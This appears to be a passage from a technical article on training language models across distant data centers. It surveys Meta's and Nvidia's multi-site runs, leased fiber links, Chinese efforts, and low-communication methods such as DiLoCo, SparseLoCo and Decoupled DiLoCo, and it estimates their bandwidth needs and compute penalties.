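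Nvidia does not state the link's bandwidth or the batch size, so the estimates here are rough. If the chips were H100s and each batch had 10 million tokens, a step would last about 14 seconds and the link would need at least 0.4 Tbps, half the capacity of one 800-gigabit channel on a fiber. A single round trip would take only 0.15% of the step, so most of the 4% loss must have come from something else, such as repeated round trips or transfers that the software could not overlap with computation.

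Nvidia's result suggests that distance is less of an obstacle than some analysts expected. Patel and colleagues calculated that a signal would take 43 milliseconds to travel between the US coasts and back, and thought this delay would be hard to overcome in standard synchronous training. Nvidia's test involved half that delay and lost very little speed.

However, the demonstration was small, and the company that ran it sells the hardware. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days would perform about 90 times as many operations per second as the demonstration did. With batches of 100 million tokens, it would need 3.4 Tbps between two sites, even if the model used all its parameters for every token, as Nemotron-4 does. More chips also bring more failures, which a short test may not reveal.

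### How Meta trained across buildings

Meta has given the most detailed account of a production system. It trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) calls this "scale-across" training and explains how Meta divided the work.

Each building contains several zones, which together hold tens of thousands of chips. The network has less capacity per chip at each higher level, which engineers express as an oversubscription ratio. At 1:8, the chips on one side of a connection could together send eight times as much data as the connection can carry. Meta's ratio between buildings ranged from about 1:3 to 1:8.

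To train Llama 4, Meta used data parallelism between buildings, pipeline parallelism between zones, and tensor, expert and context parallelism within each zone. Context parallelism divides a long text among several chips. About 11% of traffic crossed between buildings. The slowest 1% of messages took more than 85 microseconds between buildings, compared with 40 inside one. Light travels 17 kilometers through fiber in 85 microseconds, so the buildings were probably close together. Llama 4 is a borderline case of multi-site training because its buildings shared a region, but the connections between them were slower than those inside.

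Meta's form of data parallelism sends parameters between buildings as well as gradients, because each chip saves memory by storing only part of the parameters and fetching the rest when it needs them. The software fetches the next layer's parameters while the chips work on the current layer, and it sends each layer's gradient as soon as it is ready, so only the transfer for the first layer holds up the run.

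Pipeline parallelism is sometimes a better choice than data parallelism for the slowest links. Li and colleagues compared the two in small tests at a ratio of 1:16. A 17-billion-parameter model that uses every parameter for each token trained 28% faster with data parallelism on the long link, while a 40-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts trained 49% faster with pipeline parallelism there. Adding experts enlarges the gradient, which data parallelism has to send over the link, but doesn't increase the pipeline's traffic.

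The batch size can also change which method is faster, because only the pipeline's traffic grows with the batch. When Li and colleagues reduced the 17-billion-parameter model's batch from 176 texts to fewer than 88, pipeline parallelism became faster.

### What longer links would cost Meta

Meta wants to train on millions of chips in regions that may be more than 200 kilometers apart. To study this, its engineers built a test network with up to 500 kilometers of coiled fiber and simulated training runs on 100,000 chips. In one simulation, they raised the delay between buildings from 50 microseconds to one millisecond, the delay over 200 kilometers of fiber. Each training step took 7% longer with data parallelism on the long links and 10% longer with pipeline parallelism.

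Delay slowed training much more when the network also lost data. When the network dropped 0.02% of packets (the small units in which it sends data), the same increase in delay lengthened each step by 30% with data parallelism and by 93% with pipeline parallelism. Under the usual protocol, the sender has to resend the lost packet and everything it sent afterward, and it detects the loss only after a round trip. Meta loses packets more than 20 times as often between regions as inside a building. Li and colleagues suggest sending some redundant data over long links, so that the receiver can reconstruct a missing packet without waiting for it to be resent.

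The network cards can be another bottleneck. When a card spreads a transfer over several routes, the packets arrive out of order and the card must track them. One Nvidia model can track about 2 megabytes in transit per connection. If the delay is one millisecond, this limits a connection to 16 gigabits per second, regardless of how much the fiber can carry. Opening more connections helps until the cards or switches run out of resources.

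The estimate that distance hardly matters for an exchange that happens once per step may not hold if software breaks that exchange into many parts. One of Meta's simulated setups had 1,024 chips in each data-parallel group and made 62 exchanges per step, each passing small pieces of data around a ring. Delay took up most of the communication time, and a delay of one millisecond made steps much longer. A hierarchical scheme like Nvidia's sends fewer messages over the long link. In Meta's test with the 17-billion-parameter model, such a scheme made steps about 7% faster at a ratio of 1:16, but slightly slower on better links because it used more memory and required smaller microbatches.

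### What the 64.62% speed-up means

Li and colleagues' program, ScaleAcross Explorer, takes a description of the model, chips and network and searches for the arrangement of a multi-site run with the shortest training step. They report training speed-ups of up to 64.62% over the same run in the arrangement that Meta's engineers had tuned by hand for production.

The largest improvement was for the 17-billion-parameter model on 64 H100s with heavily oversubscribed links, where each step took 64.62% less time, making training 2.83 times as fast. The batch was small, so the program did better by moving pipeline parallelism to the long link and processing more text at a time. The smallest improvement in the same series of tests was 0.12%. For the 40-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with two clusters 10 kilometers apart, steps took 9% to 54% less time.

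The program helped much less at full scale, improving the step time by only 1% to 8% in simulations of the production run with 100,000 chips. Meta's engineers had already chosen the best type of parallelism for the links between buildings, and the remaining gain came from using fewer pipeline stages inside each building. None of these speed-ups measures the advantage or disadvantage of using several sites instead of one.

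### Long-distance links for rent

Smaller cloud companies have begun to sell such connections. WhiteFiber, which rents out AI chips, joined two clusters of Nvidia H200s over 83 kilometers of leased fiber, using 12 strands. The link carried 111.2 Tbps with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, within 8% of the physical minimum, according to company figures in StorageReview's *WhiteFiber’s Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster*. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company put the system on sale in October 2026.

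In theory, that is just enough for the 10²⁷ FLOP mixture-of-experts run that needs 110 Tbps. WhiteFiber measured the link but has not published results for a large model trained over it. Nvidia sells a competing system, Spectrum-XGS, but has disclosed fewer field measurements than WhiteFiber, according to StorageReview.

### China

China is the most important follower, but the evidence for multi-site training there is thin. The best-documented work is *DiLoCoX* (2025), a paper by researchers from the state-owned operator China Mobile and the startup Zero Gravity Labs. They trained a model with 107 billion parameters over a network of only 1 gigabit per second. At that speed, sending the model's full gradient once in 16-bit precision would take almost half an hour. Each copy of the model therefore trained alone for many steps, compressed its updates before sending them, and kept training while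 they were in transit.

The researchers report that this was 357 times as fast as ordinary data parallelism over the same slow network, with little loss of quality. With ordinary data parallelism, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting on that network, so the speedup does not show that the method can compete with a single fast cluster. The paper demonstrates the technique at a large model size but does not describe a finished model that people use.

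Press reports in December 2025 described the Future Network Test Facility, a national research network, as a computing pool 2,000 kilometers across that could reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. This is physically plausible, since light needs only 10 milliseconds to cover that distance and Nvidia lost only 4% of efficiency over 1,000 kilometers. But an efficiency figure means little unless the model, the number of chips and the batch size are also given.

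China Telecom, China Unicom and Huawei have also promoted long-distance training, and the two operators have the advantage of owning fiber networks. Detailed technical accounts of their tests are hard to find, and there is no well-documented case of a leading Chinese model trained across distant sites. Chinese developers may have done it without saying so; Google and OpenAI have also disclosed little about their own sites. Public evidence so far shows only that Chinese groups are working on the technique and have demonstrated parts of it.

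### How far the record reaches

Little is known about where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic trained their leading models of 2026. In 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that all three were already carrying out plans to train across several campuses, but there is no public confirmation that Anthropic has done so. Meta trained its later model Muse Wonder at one site, despite its experience with Llama 4.

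The confirmed production runs mostly joined large groups of chips over fast private links. The sites were probably tens of kilometers apart where the distance can be estimated, and the documented run over 1,000 kilometers was a demonstration. Another developer with good fiber between a few large sites could copy this approach, but there is much less evidence that training across sites would work over ordinary internet connections.

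Patel and colleagues also expected developers to shift toward asynchronous training, in which sites no longer wait for one another at every step. Google has experimented with this in a project called Decoupled DiLoCo, but it trained Gemini 2.5 synchronously. Meta considered only methods that leave the results of training unchanged, because other methods would make it harder for its researchers to tune and debug models. A developer with slow links between its sites cannot rule out those other methods.

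## How do low-communication methods let sites work apart?

With ordinary data parallelism, two sites need a link of at least 1.6 Tbps to train a trillion-parameter model in 10-second steps. Low-communication training needs far less, because each replica trains alone for many steps between exchanges and often compresses what it sends. But the replicas' weights diverge between exchanges, so the finished model differs from one trained on a single cluster and may be worse. Most current methods build on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023.

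### DiLoCo step by step

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe training as an inner loop, in which the replicas work separately, and an outer loop, which brings them back together. All M replicas begin a round with the same shared parameters, θ. Each takes H training steps on its own share of the data, with its own copy of the AdamW optimizer. Replica m ends the round with parameters θₘ, and its outer gradient is the difference

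Δₘ = θ − θₘ.

The replicas exchange their outer gradients and compute the average, Δ. A second optimizer then uses Δ as if it were an ordinary gradient. In DiLoCo this outer optimizer is Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total v of the changes from earlier rounds:

v ← βv + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + βv).

Each replica copies the new θ and starts another round. Douillard and colleagues set the outer learning rate α to 0.7, the momentum β to 0.9 and, in most experiments, H to 500.

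Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.96. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. Averaging the two replicas would set the parameter to 0.93. In the first round, DiLoCo moves it a little further, by 0.7 × (0.07 + 0.9 × 0.07) = 0.093. If the average stays at 0.07, the parameter moves by 0.133 in the second round, and the movement per round approaches 0.49, seven times the average. Changes that keep reversing direction mostly cancel in the running total.

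An outer gradient has one entry for every parameter, so it is as large as an ordinary gradient. DiLoCo reduces traffic only because the replicas send one every H steps. A longer interval reduces traffic more but lets the replicas drift further apart. In the 2023 tests, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 2.9% higher with H = 1,000 than with H = 50. The replicas don't share AdamW's running averages. Douillard and colleagues tried sharing them, but this tripled the traffic without improving the model much.

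### Why plain averaging does worse

Training apart and averaging later is an older idea than DiLoCo. In 2017, McMahan and colleagues proposed federated averaging, in which phones train a shared model on their users' private data and a server averages the results. Stich (2018) analyzed a similar method, local SGD, as a way to reduce communication between machines. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the simplest optimizer and subtracts a multiple of the gradient. Other researchers replaced the plain average with a second optimizer. Huo and colleagues (2020) used Nesterov momentum for this, as DiLoCo later did, but with two replicas of a one-layer model that synchronized every 20 steps. DiLoCo added AdamW as the inner optimizer and synchronized much less often. Douillard and colleagues tested it with up to 64 replicas on transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

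Setting α to 1 and β to 0 turns the outer loop into plain averaging, which performed poorly in their tests. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) measured how much the momentum contributes by training models with 512 million parameters on eight replicas that synchronized every 15 steps. The final loss, another measure of prediction error, was 2.87 without outer momentum, 2.76 with it, and 2.69 with ordinary data parallelism, so momentum closed about 60% of the gap to data parallelism.

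A likely reason is that averaging makes the steps too short. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) found in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* that for most of training, the outer gradients of different replicas are almost at right angles to each other. The average of M such vectors of equal length is about 1/√M as long as each one, or 35% as long with eight replicas. Momentum lengthens the step again in directions that persist from round to round. The 2023 paper offers a related hypothesis, that Nesterov's correction is especially useful when each outer gradient covers hundreds of steps.

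### Average and peak bandwidth

With H = 100, DiLoCo reduces the average traffic between sites a hundredfold. But the replicas still send the whole outer gradient at once, and their chips sit idle until the exchange is over. To keep these pauses short, a developer has to pay for a link much faster than the average traffic requires, even though it is unused between exchanges.

Streaming DiLoCo spreads the traffic out by dividing the model into fragments of three layers each, which the replicas synchronize at different times. A model with 108 layers has 36 fragments, so with H = 100 the replicas synchronize one every two or three steps. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between synchronizations. The total traffic stays the same, but each burst is a thirty-sixth as large.

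The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged outer gradient arrives a few steps later, each replica applies the outer optimizer to the old shared copy of the fragment and blends the result with its own current version, usually in equal parts. Douillard and colleagues found that delays of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. They recommend delays of at most five steps, because longer ones hardly reduced the waiting time in their simulations.

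Finally, the replicas send each value in 4 bits instead of 16 or 32. One bit holds the sign and three hold an exponent, so a value records only the direction of a change and its approximate size. The receiver adds the values in 32-bit precision. Sending values in 4 bits caused no visible loss of quality in models with up to 4 billion parameters.

Douillard and colleagues simulated the link speed each method needs to train a 100-billion-parameter model with H = 100 and 4.9-second steps. The table gives the speed, in gigabits per second (Gbps), needed for the chips to spend a given share of their time computing rather than waiting for the link.

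| Method | 50% of the time | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 184 | 391 | 472 |
| DiLoCo | 3.0 | 49 | 184 |
| DiLoCo with fragments | 2.4 | 11 | 19 |
| Fragments and overlap | 1.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Fragments, overlap and 4-bit values | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

DiLoCo needs a link one-sixtieth as fast as data parallelism does if the chips can sit idle half the time, but about 40% as fast if they can sit idle only 1% of the time, because each burst of data must then be sent quickly. At the 1% level, most of the improvement comes from sending the data in fragments and overlapping communication with computation. The simulation covers only the links between sites and assumes the networks inside them are never a bottleneck.

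Sending the model in fragments also seems to make it safe to overlap communication with training. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports tests with 1.5-billion-parameter models in which the replicas trained for five steps while exchanging the whole model. The loss spiked whenever an update arrived, and training broke down after about 900 steps with H = 100 and after about 500 with H = 30. When only a small part of the model changes at a time, the rest can apparently compensate.

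DiLoCo stores the shared parameters and the outer momentum, which adds two-thirds to the memory used by the parameters and AdamW's records. When the model is synchronized in fragments, the chips need this extra data only for the fragment that is due, and the rest can stay in the host computer's ordinary memory. For a 100-billion-parameter model, this reduces the extra chip memory to about 2%.

### A trillion parameters at 4 gigabits per second

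In the trillion-parameter example, two sites with 10-second steps and H = 100 synchronize each parameter once every 1,000 seconds. At 4 bits per value, each site sends 4 terabits in that time, or 4 Gbps on average. This is 1/400 of the 1.6 Tbps required for data parallelism. Synchronizing less often reduces the traffic by a factor of 100, and using fewer bits per value reduces it by another factor of 4.

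The peak depends on how much of the transfer can overlap with training. For the versions that pause, the table assumes the developer accepts a 5% delay.

| Method | Sent at one time | Time available | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 16-bit, spread over the whole step | 16 terabits | 10 seconds | 1.6 Tbps |
| DiLoCo, 16-bit, chips pause | 16 terabits | 50 seconds | 320 Gbps |
| DiLoCo, 4-bit, chips pause | 4 terabits | 50 seconds | 80 Gbps |
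| 36 fragments, 4-bit, one step of overlap | 111 gigabits | 10 seconds | 11 Gbps |
| 36 fragments, 4-bit, three steps of overlap | 111 gigabits | 28 seconds | 4 Gbps |

In the last row, sending each fragment takes until the next one is due, so the link is always busy and the peak equals the average. A 10 Gbps business internet connection would be enough. With more than two sites, the load on each rises toward twice the two-site load, as in any all-reduce, and somewhat more if the sums of the 4-bit values need extra bits.

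These methods cut the bandwidth that sparse models need by the same factor. With H = 100 and 4-bit values, the 10²⁷ FLOP mixture-of-experts run that needs 110 Tbps with data parallelism would need an average of 275 Gbps, about a third of one 800-gigabit channel on a fiber. Bandwidth would be a minor expense even for a run near the frontier, if the model still learns as well.

Home connections are still too slow for models of this size. At 60 megabits per second, sending 4 terabits takes more than 18 hours, but the replicas would be ready for the next exchange after 17 minutes.

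### Sending only the largest changes

A replica can reduce communication further by omitting most of its outer gradient. In top-k compression, it sends only the k largest entries in each block of values. Discarding the rest would lose many small changes that add up over time. With error feedback, the replica stores what it did not send and adds it to the next update. Seide and colleagues used this technique to compress gradients as early as 2014.

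SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi and colleagues introduced, combines both with DiLoCo's long intervals. Each replica keeps a buffer eₘ of unsent changes. After H steps of training it computes

eₘ ← βeₘ + Δₘ

sₘ = Q(Top-k(eₘ))

eₘ ← eₘ − sₘ.

Q rounds each selected value to 2 bits, and β is 0.95, so old leftovers slowly fade. The replicas exchange the messages sₘ and subtract α times their average from the shared parameters. Suppose an entry must exceed 0.05 to be among the largest in its block, and one parameter's outer gradient is 0.02 every round. Its buffer entry grows from 0.02 to 0.039 to 0.057, so the replica sends the accumulated change in the third round.

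Adding top-k compression to standard DiLoCo works badly, even with error feedback. Douillard and colleagues had already found that dropping values harmed the model more than rounding them in Streaming DiLoCo. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that the outer momentum keeps repeating the few large changes that were sent, until they dominate later updates. SparseLoCo therefore drops outer momentum and relies instead on the error-feedback buffer, which also accumulates changes over many rounds. To test this explanation, the researchers gave each replica its own momentum and removed the largest quarter of its entries after every exchange, as top-k compression would. The loss was 2.761, compared with 2.760 for standard DiLoCo.

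Each message must also include the addresses of the selected entries, which at this level of compression take more space than the values. In a block of 4,096 entries, a plain address needs 12 bits. Sarfi and colleagues reduced this to 6.6 bits by encoding the 128 addresses in a block together. With its 2-bit value, each selected entry then takes 8.6 bits, but only one entry in 32 is sent, so the average is 0.27 bits per parameter. For the 512-million-parameter model, one message was 17 megabytes, compared with 512 megabytes for DiLoCo with 8-bit values and about a gigabyte for an ordinary gradient.

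These savings shrink as the interval gets longer, because more of the parameters change in ways that matter and each replica has to send a larger share of them. With eight replicas and H = 15, sending 3% of the entries gave the lowest loss. With H = 100, that was too little, and SparseLoCo needed about 12% to do better than DiLoCo. At that density, efficient encoding would take roughly 0.8 bits per parameter, a fifth of what Streaming DiLoCo uses. The trillion-parameter example would then need about 0.8 Gbps on average instead of 4.

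Compressed messages are also harder to combine. Each replica selects different entries, so the sum of several messages is less sparse than any one of them, and an ordinary all-reduce loses much of its advantage. The simplest alternative is for every replica to download all the others' messages. Uploads stay small but downloads grow with the number of replicas, so this method suits internet connections that download faster than they upload.

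SparseLoCo can also send fragments at different times. Sarfi and colleagues split a 1-billion-parameter model into three fragments and cut peak traffic to a third, with no change in the final loss.

### Replicas that do not wait for each other

In all the methods so far, replicas have to reach the same point in training before they can finish an exchange, so the faster ones wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google DeepMind and Google Research, 2026) removes this requirement. It connects all replicas to a central synchronizer instead of to each other.

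The synchronizer runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared parameters and the outer momentum. The replicas train without stopping and report their progress after every step. When a fragment is due to be synchronized, the synchronizer waits until a minimum number of replicas, the quorum, has reported. It collects their versions of the fragment, computes the average change, applies the outer optimizer and sends out the result. Each replica replaces its own version when the new one arrives. The quorum in most experiments was a single replica, so no slow or broken site could hold up the rest.

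With such a small quorum, the synchronizer might often update the model from one replica's work alone. It therefore uses any spare time to wait for others, which the team calls a grace window. The spare time is

slack = τ × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize),

where τ is the number of steps that may pass before a new fragment must arrive. If τ is 2, a step takes 10 seconds, the quorum takes 3 and the exchange takes 5, the slack is 12 seconds. The synchronizer can spend most of this waiting for more replicas without delaying anyone.

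Replicas that run at different speeds have done different amounts of work when they send their updates. The synchronizer therefore weights each replica by the number of tokens it has processed since its last update, multiplied by its tokens per step. With equal batch sizes, a replica that took half as many steps as another gets half the weight. If it took the same number of steps with batches half the size, it gets a quarter of the weight, because each step used fewer tokens and was also noisier.

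The team also changed how the synchronizer averages the outer gradients. These are nearly at right angles to one another, so their ordinary average gets shorter as replicas join, and the developer would have to retune the outer optimizer. To avoid this, the synchronizer averages the lengths and directions separately and multiplies the two. This made little difference with eight replicas but clearly improved the model with 16. The embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, did better with the ordinary average.

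Streaming DiLoCo's fragments consist of whole layers, and some are much larger than others. Decoupled DiLoCo divided the model's individual matrices into 24 fragments of similar size and synchronized one at every step, so each fragment was synchronized every 24 steps (H = 24) and the traffic was nearly constant. In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model training at two sites with one-second steps, keeping the chips busy 95% of the time required a 113 Gbps link with data parallelism, 1.9 Gbps with Decoupled DiLoCo, and 0.49 Gbps when Decoupled DiLoCo used 4-bit values. In a real test with a 12-billion-parameter model, eight replicas spread across four regions of the United States trained about as fast as eight at one site.

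### How much an update can lose in transit

Experiments suggest that outer gradients tolerate heavy compression, but only up to a point. In the Decoupled DiLoCo team's tests, 4-bit values raised the loss by 0.09%, while 2-bit values raised it by 32% and 1-bit values by 83%. SparseLoCo works with 2 bits, probably because its buffer carries the rounding errors forward, but it also failed with 1 bit.

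In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) examines what this tolerance means for the design of long-distance links. Engineers normally build such links to deliver data without errors 99.999% of the time. Reddy simulated four sites exchanging DiLoCo updates with a central hub over 1,000 kilometers of fiber, then degraded the link. Most of the measurements come from a network with only 22,000 parameters, at most a ten-millionth the size of a large language model.

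This network needed about 5 bits per value. The loss rose by 0.4% with 5 bits, 1.8% with 4 and 5.2% with 3. This means the network could tolerate random errors of up to about 14% of the update's length. Each site could also miss 2% of the rounds with little effect on the loss, but missing 10% raised it by about 2.4%.

A few bits have to arrive intact, however. In Reddy's format, every 32 values share an 8-bit scale that sets their overall size. An error in one value acts like a little extra noise, but an error in the scale can make all 32 values far too large. With one in a thousand scale bits wrong, all eight training runs failed when the errors were scattered, and none failed when the same number of errors came in a few long bursts. A site should therefore check each packet and discard any that are damaged, since a missing update does much less harm than a corrupted one.

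Errors can also build up if each site applies a slightly different version of the shared update. With 4-bit values, the penalty in the small network grew from 1.8% after 40 rounds to 86% after 640. The penalty disappeared when the hub rounded the update first and applied the same rounded version the sites received.

For a network operator, most of the benefit comes from sending fewer bits. A fiber channel carried three times as many updates at 5 bits per value as at 16. Allowing the link to be down 2% of the time let the operator run it with a smaller safety margin, but this added only 6%. A developer who already uses 4-bit values would gain little from a specially designed link.

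The results for language models are less conclusive. Reddy trained one with 70 million parameters from scratch for up to 340 rounds, and even 1-bit values did no harm. But the model was far from fully trained, and the 1-bit format failed on the small network, which was fully trained. Reddy concludes that the requirement is between 1 and 5 bits. Google's much longer runs support 4 bits as a safe choice for now.

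### Splitting the layers of one model

DiLoCo and its successors require each site to hold a whole replica of the model. A data center can do this easily. At 16 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes 16 terabytes, which fits in the memory of about 200 H100s, plus some more for intermediate results. A volunteer with one gaming card, or even a university with one eight-chip machine, has far too little memory. Such participants can join only if the software splits the model between them, as *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) points out.

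The usual way to split a model's layers across sites is pipeline parallelism, in which communication grows more slowly than computation as models get larger. Doubling a layer's width roughly quadruples the work per token but only doubles the data the machine must send. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) used this to train over slow and unreliable connections. Several machines hold each block of layers, and the software sends each microbatch through them along a random path. If a machine drops out, others take over its work. The researchers trained a model with a billion parameters on inexpensive chips with links below 200 megabits per second. The model would have had about 13 billion parameters if its layers had not shared them.

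Pipeline traffic is harder to reduce than DiLoCo's because the machines have to pass on results during every step and can't wait 100 steps to communicate. Compression is also riskier, because a rounding error in a layer's output goes straight into the next layer and can grow, whereas one in an outer gradient is averaged with other replicas' updates.

*Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025), part of the company Pluralis Research's Protocol Models work, describes a way around this. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum and passes the sum on. The researchers noticed that the matrices producing these outputs come to use only a few directions as training proceeds, so they restrict them all to the same k directions from the start. The sum is then the token's starting vector plus a part that k numbers describe completely.

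Let X be the sum for one token, with d numbers, E the fixed part of the starting vector, and U a matrix with d rows and k columns that lists the allowed directions. The sender transmits

c = (X − E)U,

and the receiver, which has its own copies of U and E, recovers

X = cUᵀ + E.

If d is 4,096 and k is 41, this sends a hundredth of the data, and the receiver gets X back exactly. The corrections in the backward pass shrink in the same way. The restriction means the model's layers can express less, so the software slowly adjusts the allowed directions during training to limit the damage. Ramasinghe and colleagues report that models trained this way over links of 80 megabits per second learned as well as uncompressed models over links of 100 gigabits per second. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with its layers in four regions of the world.

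DeepSeek-V4-Pro passes on 7,168 numbers per token. If it were trained as a pipeline with batches of 63 million tokens and 16-bit values, a boundary between two sites would carry 7.2 terabits in each direction per step. Two full DiLoCo replicas with H = 100 and 4-bit values would exchange 6.4 terabits every 100 steps, less than a hundredth as much per step. Hundredfold compression would make the pipeline's traffic about equal to DiLoCo's, if it worked for a model this large. The pipeline would still depend on the link at every step, while DiLoCo replicas can train through a short outage. A developer whose sites can each hold the whole model therefore has little reason to split it.

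The two approaches can be combined: a group of small machines forms one replica by splitting the layers, and several such groups synchronize occasionally. In *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026), the machines that hold the same block of layers in different replicas apply SparseLoCo's formulas to that block alone. *Agora* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Pluralis-8B, whose 32 layers form seven pipeline stages. The machines within a replica exchange compressed layer outputs, and machines with the same stage regularly average a small part of their parameters. Many small machines can then contribute without each becoming a separate replica, which matters because DiLoCo benefits less from each replica added.

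## How much compute or quality do these methods lose?

To measure how much quality a model loses when its replicas train apart, researchers train it twice, once with ordinary data parallelism and once with a low-communication method. Both runs use the same number of parameters and amount of text, and therefore the same compute. The researchers then compare the two models on benchmarks or on text that neither has seen.

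### Turning a gap in loss into a cost in compute

Quality is usually measured by the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each actual next token in a test text. Two methods often differ in loss by less than 1%, but loss falls so slowly as models grow that even a 1% gap can take a lot of extra compute to close.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, give the numbers needed for the conversion. They fitted a curve to a series of ordinary data-parallel runs and found that a model with N parameters reaches a loss of about

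L = 18.1 / N^0.0953.

Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of N, and loss fell with compute to the power 0.048. If a method raises the loss by a fraction g, the developer has to multiply the compute by about

(1 + g)^21

to make up for it. A loss 1% higher costs 23% more compute, and one 5% higher costs almost three times as much.

The rule assumes loss can fall to zero, but text is never fully predictable. *DistP* (2026), a study of learning rates in this kind of training, instead fits loss as a fixed floor plus a term that shrinks with compute. As a model nears the floor, each further 1% reduction in loss takes more compute. Progress slows somewhat in the largest data-parallel runs by Charles and colleagues, where going from 4 to 10 billion parameters took 6.25 times the compute and lowered the loss from 2.224 to 2.090. At that rate, a 1% reduction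 takes 34% more compute instead of 23%. Conversions below that don't give a range use the simple rule, so they are probably a little low for large models.

### The DiLoCo scaling laws

Charles and colleagues at Google trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four and eight DiLoCo replicas that synchronized every 30 steps. Each replica stands for a site whose chips use data parallelism among themselves, so eight replicas correspond to eight data centers. For each combination of model size and replica count, the researchers searched for the best learning rates and batch size, and they ran a similar search for data parallelism without DiLoCo. They used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, which they trained without a search and with at most four replicas.

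The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with data parallelism.

| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

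DiLoCo does better relative to data parallelism as models grow. With eight replicas, the smallest model would need 2.2 times the compute to match data-parallel training, while the 2.4-billion-parameter model would need only 1.25 times. With two replicas, DiLoCo slightly outperformed data parallelism at 2.4 billion parameters and above.

With four replicas, however, the gap stopped narrowing. Based on the reported losses, it was 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. The fitted curves had implied that four replicas would overtake data parallelism at around 4 billion parameters. They also implied a data-parallel loss of about 2.02 at 10 billion parameters, 3% below the actual loss. That error is more than ten times the difference between the methods, so the curves cannot predict which method would do better at frontier scale. The measured gap is a better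 guide. At 10 billion parameters, four replicas needed 6% to 9% more compute than data parallelism.

DiLoCo beat data parallelism at every size even with a single replica. With no other replicas to exchange updates with, it saves no communication and only adds an extra momentum step every 30 steps. *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients* (2026) cites other work that found the same benefit with one worker. A developer with one giant site could use this method too, so ordinary data parallelism is a rather weak baseline. Compared with single-replica DiLoCo, two replicas do equally well at 10 billion parameters, while four need 11% to 15% more compute. Eight replicas need 36% more at 2.4 billion parameters.

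DiLoCo also works well with larger batches than data parallelism does. According to the fitted curves, the best batch size for the 2.4-billion-parameter model was about two and a half times as large with two DiLoCo replicas as with data parallelism, and three and a half times as large with eight. As Charles and colleagues increased the batch size, data parallelism began to do worse than DiLoCo with two or four replicas, and eventually worse than DiLoCo with eight. Frontier developers use very large batches to keep all their chips busy, so comparing each method at its best batch size may make DiLoCo look worse than it would in practice. But both methods used the AdamW optimizer. In NVIDIA's tests, Muon handled large batches much better than AdamW, so using Muon for the data-parallel baseline might remove part of DiLoCo's advantage.

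### Longer intervals and more text

A 30-step interval is short for slow links. The earlier example of a trillion-parameter model on a 4 gigabit-per-second (Gbps) link assumed 100 steps. Charles and colleagues tried intervals of up to 300 steps and found that longer intervals raised the loss, though less so in larger models.

In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained eight replicas of a 178-million-parameter model and retuned the settings for each synchronization interval. The loss was 2.950 with 30 steps between synchronizations, 2.976 with 120 and 3.008 with 240. Synchronizing a quarter as often therefore required about 20% more compute to reach the same loss, and synchronizing an eighth as often required about 50% more. The penalty should be smaller for a large model, but a developer with slow links has to add it to the penalty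 for having several replicas.

The number of tokens per parameter seems to matter less. Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39, and DeepSeek-V3 on 400 per active parameter. Charles and colleagues repeated some of their runs with 80 and 320 tokens per parameter and up to four replicas. The differences between methods hardly changed, although they had not retuned anything.

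### From eight replicas to 10,000

According to Epoch AI's summary of the same results, going from one replica to eight is like dividing training compute by 1.5. Applying the conversion rule to the individual losses gives a factor of 1.5 for the model with 550 million parameters and 1.4 for the one with 2.4 billion.

Epoch AI extended the figure to 10,000 participants. If every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the compute required by 1.5, then 10,000 replicas (8^4.43) require 1.5^4.43, or about 6, times the compute. Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate and adds that a network could compensate by training for longer or recruiting more machines.

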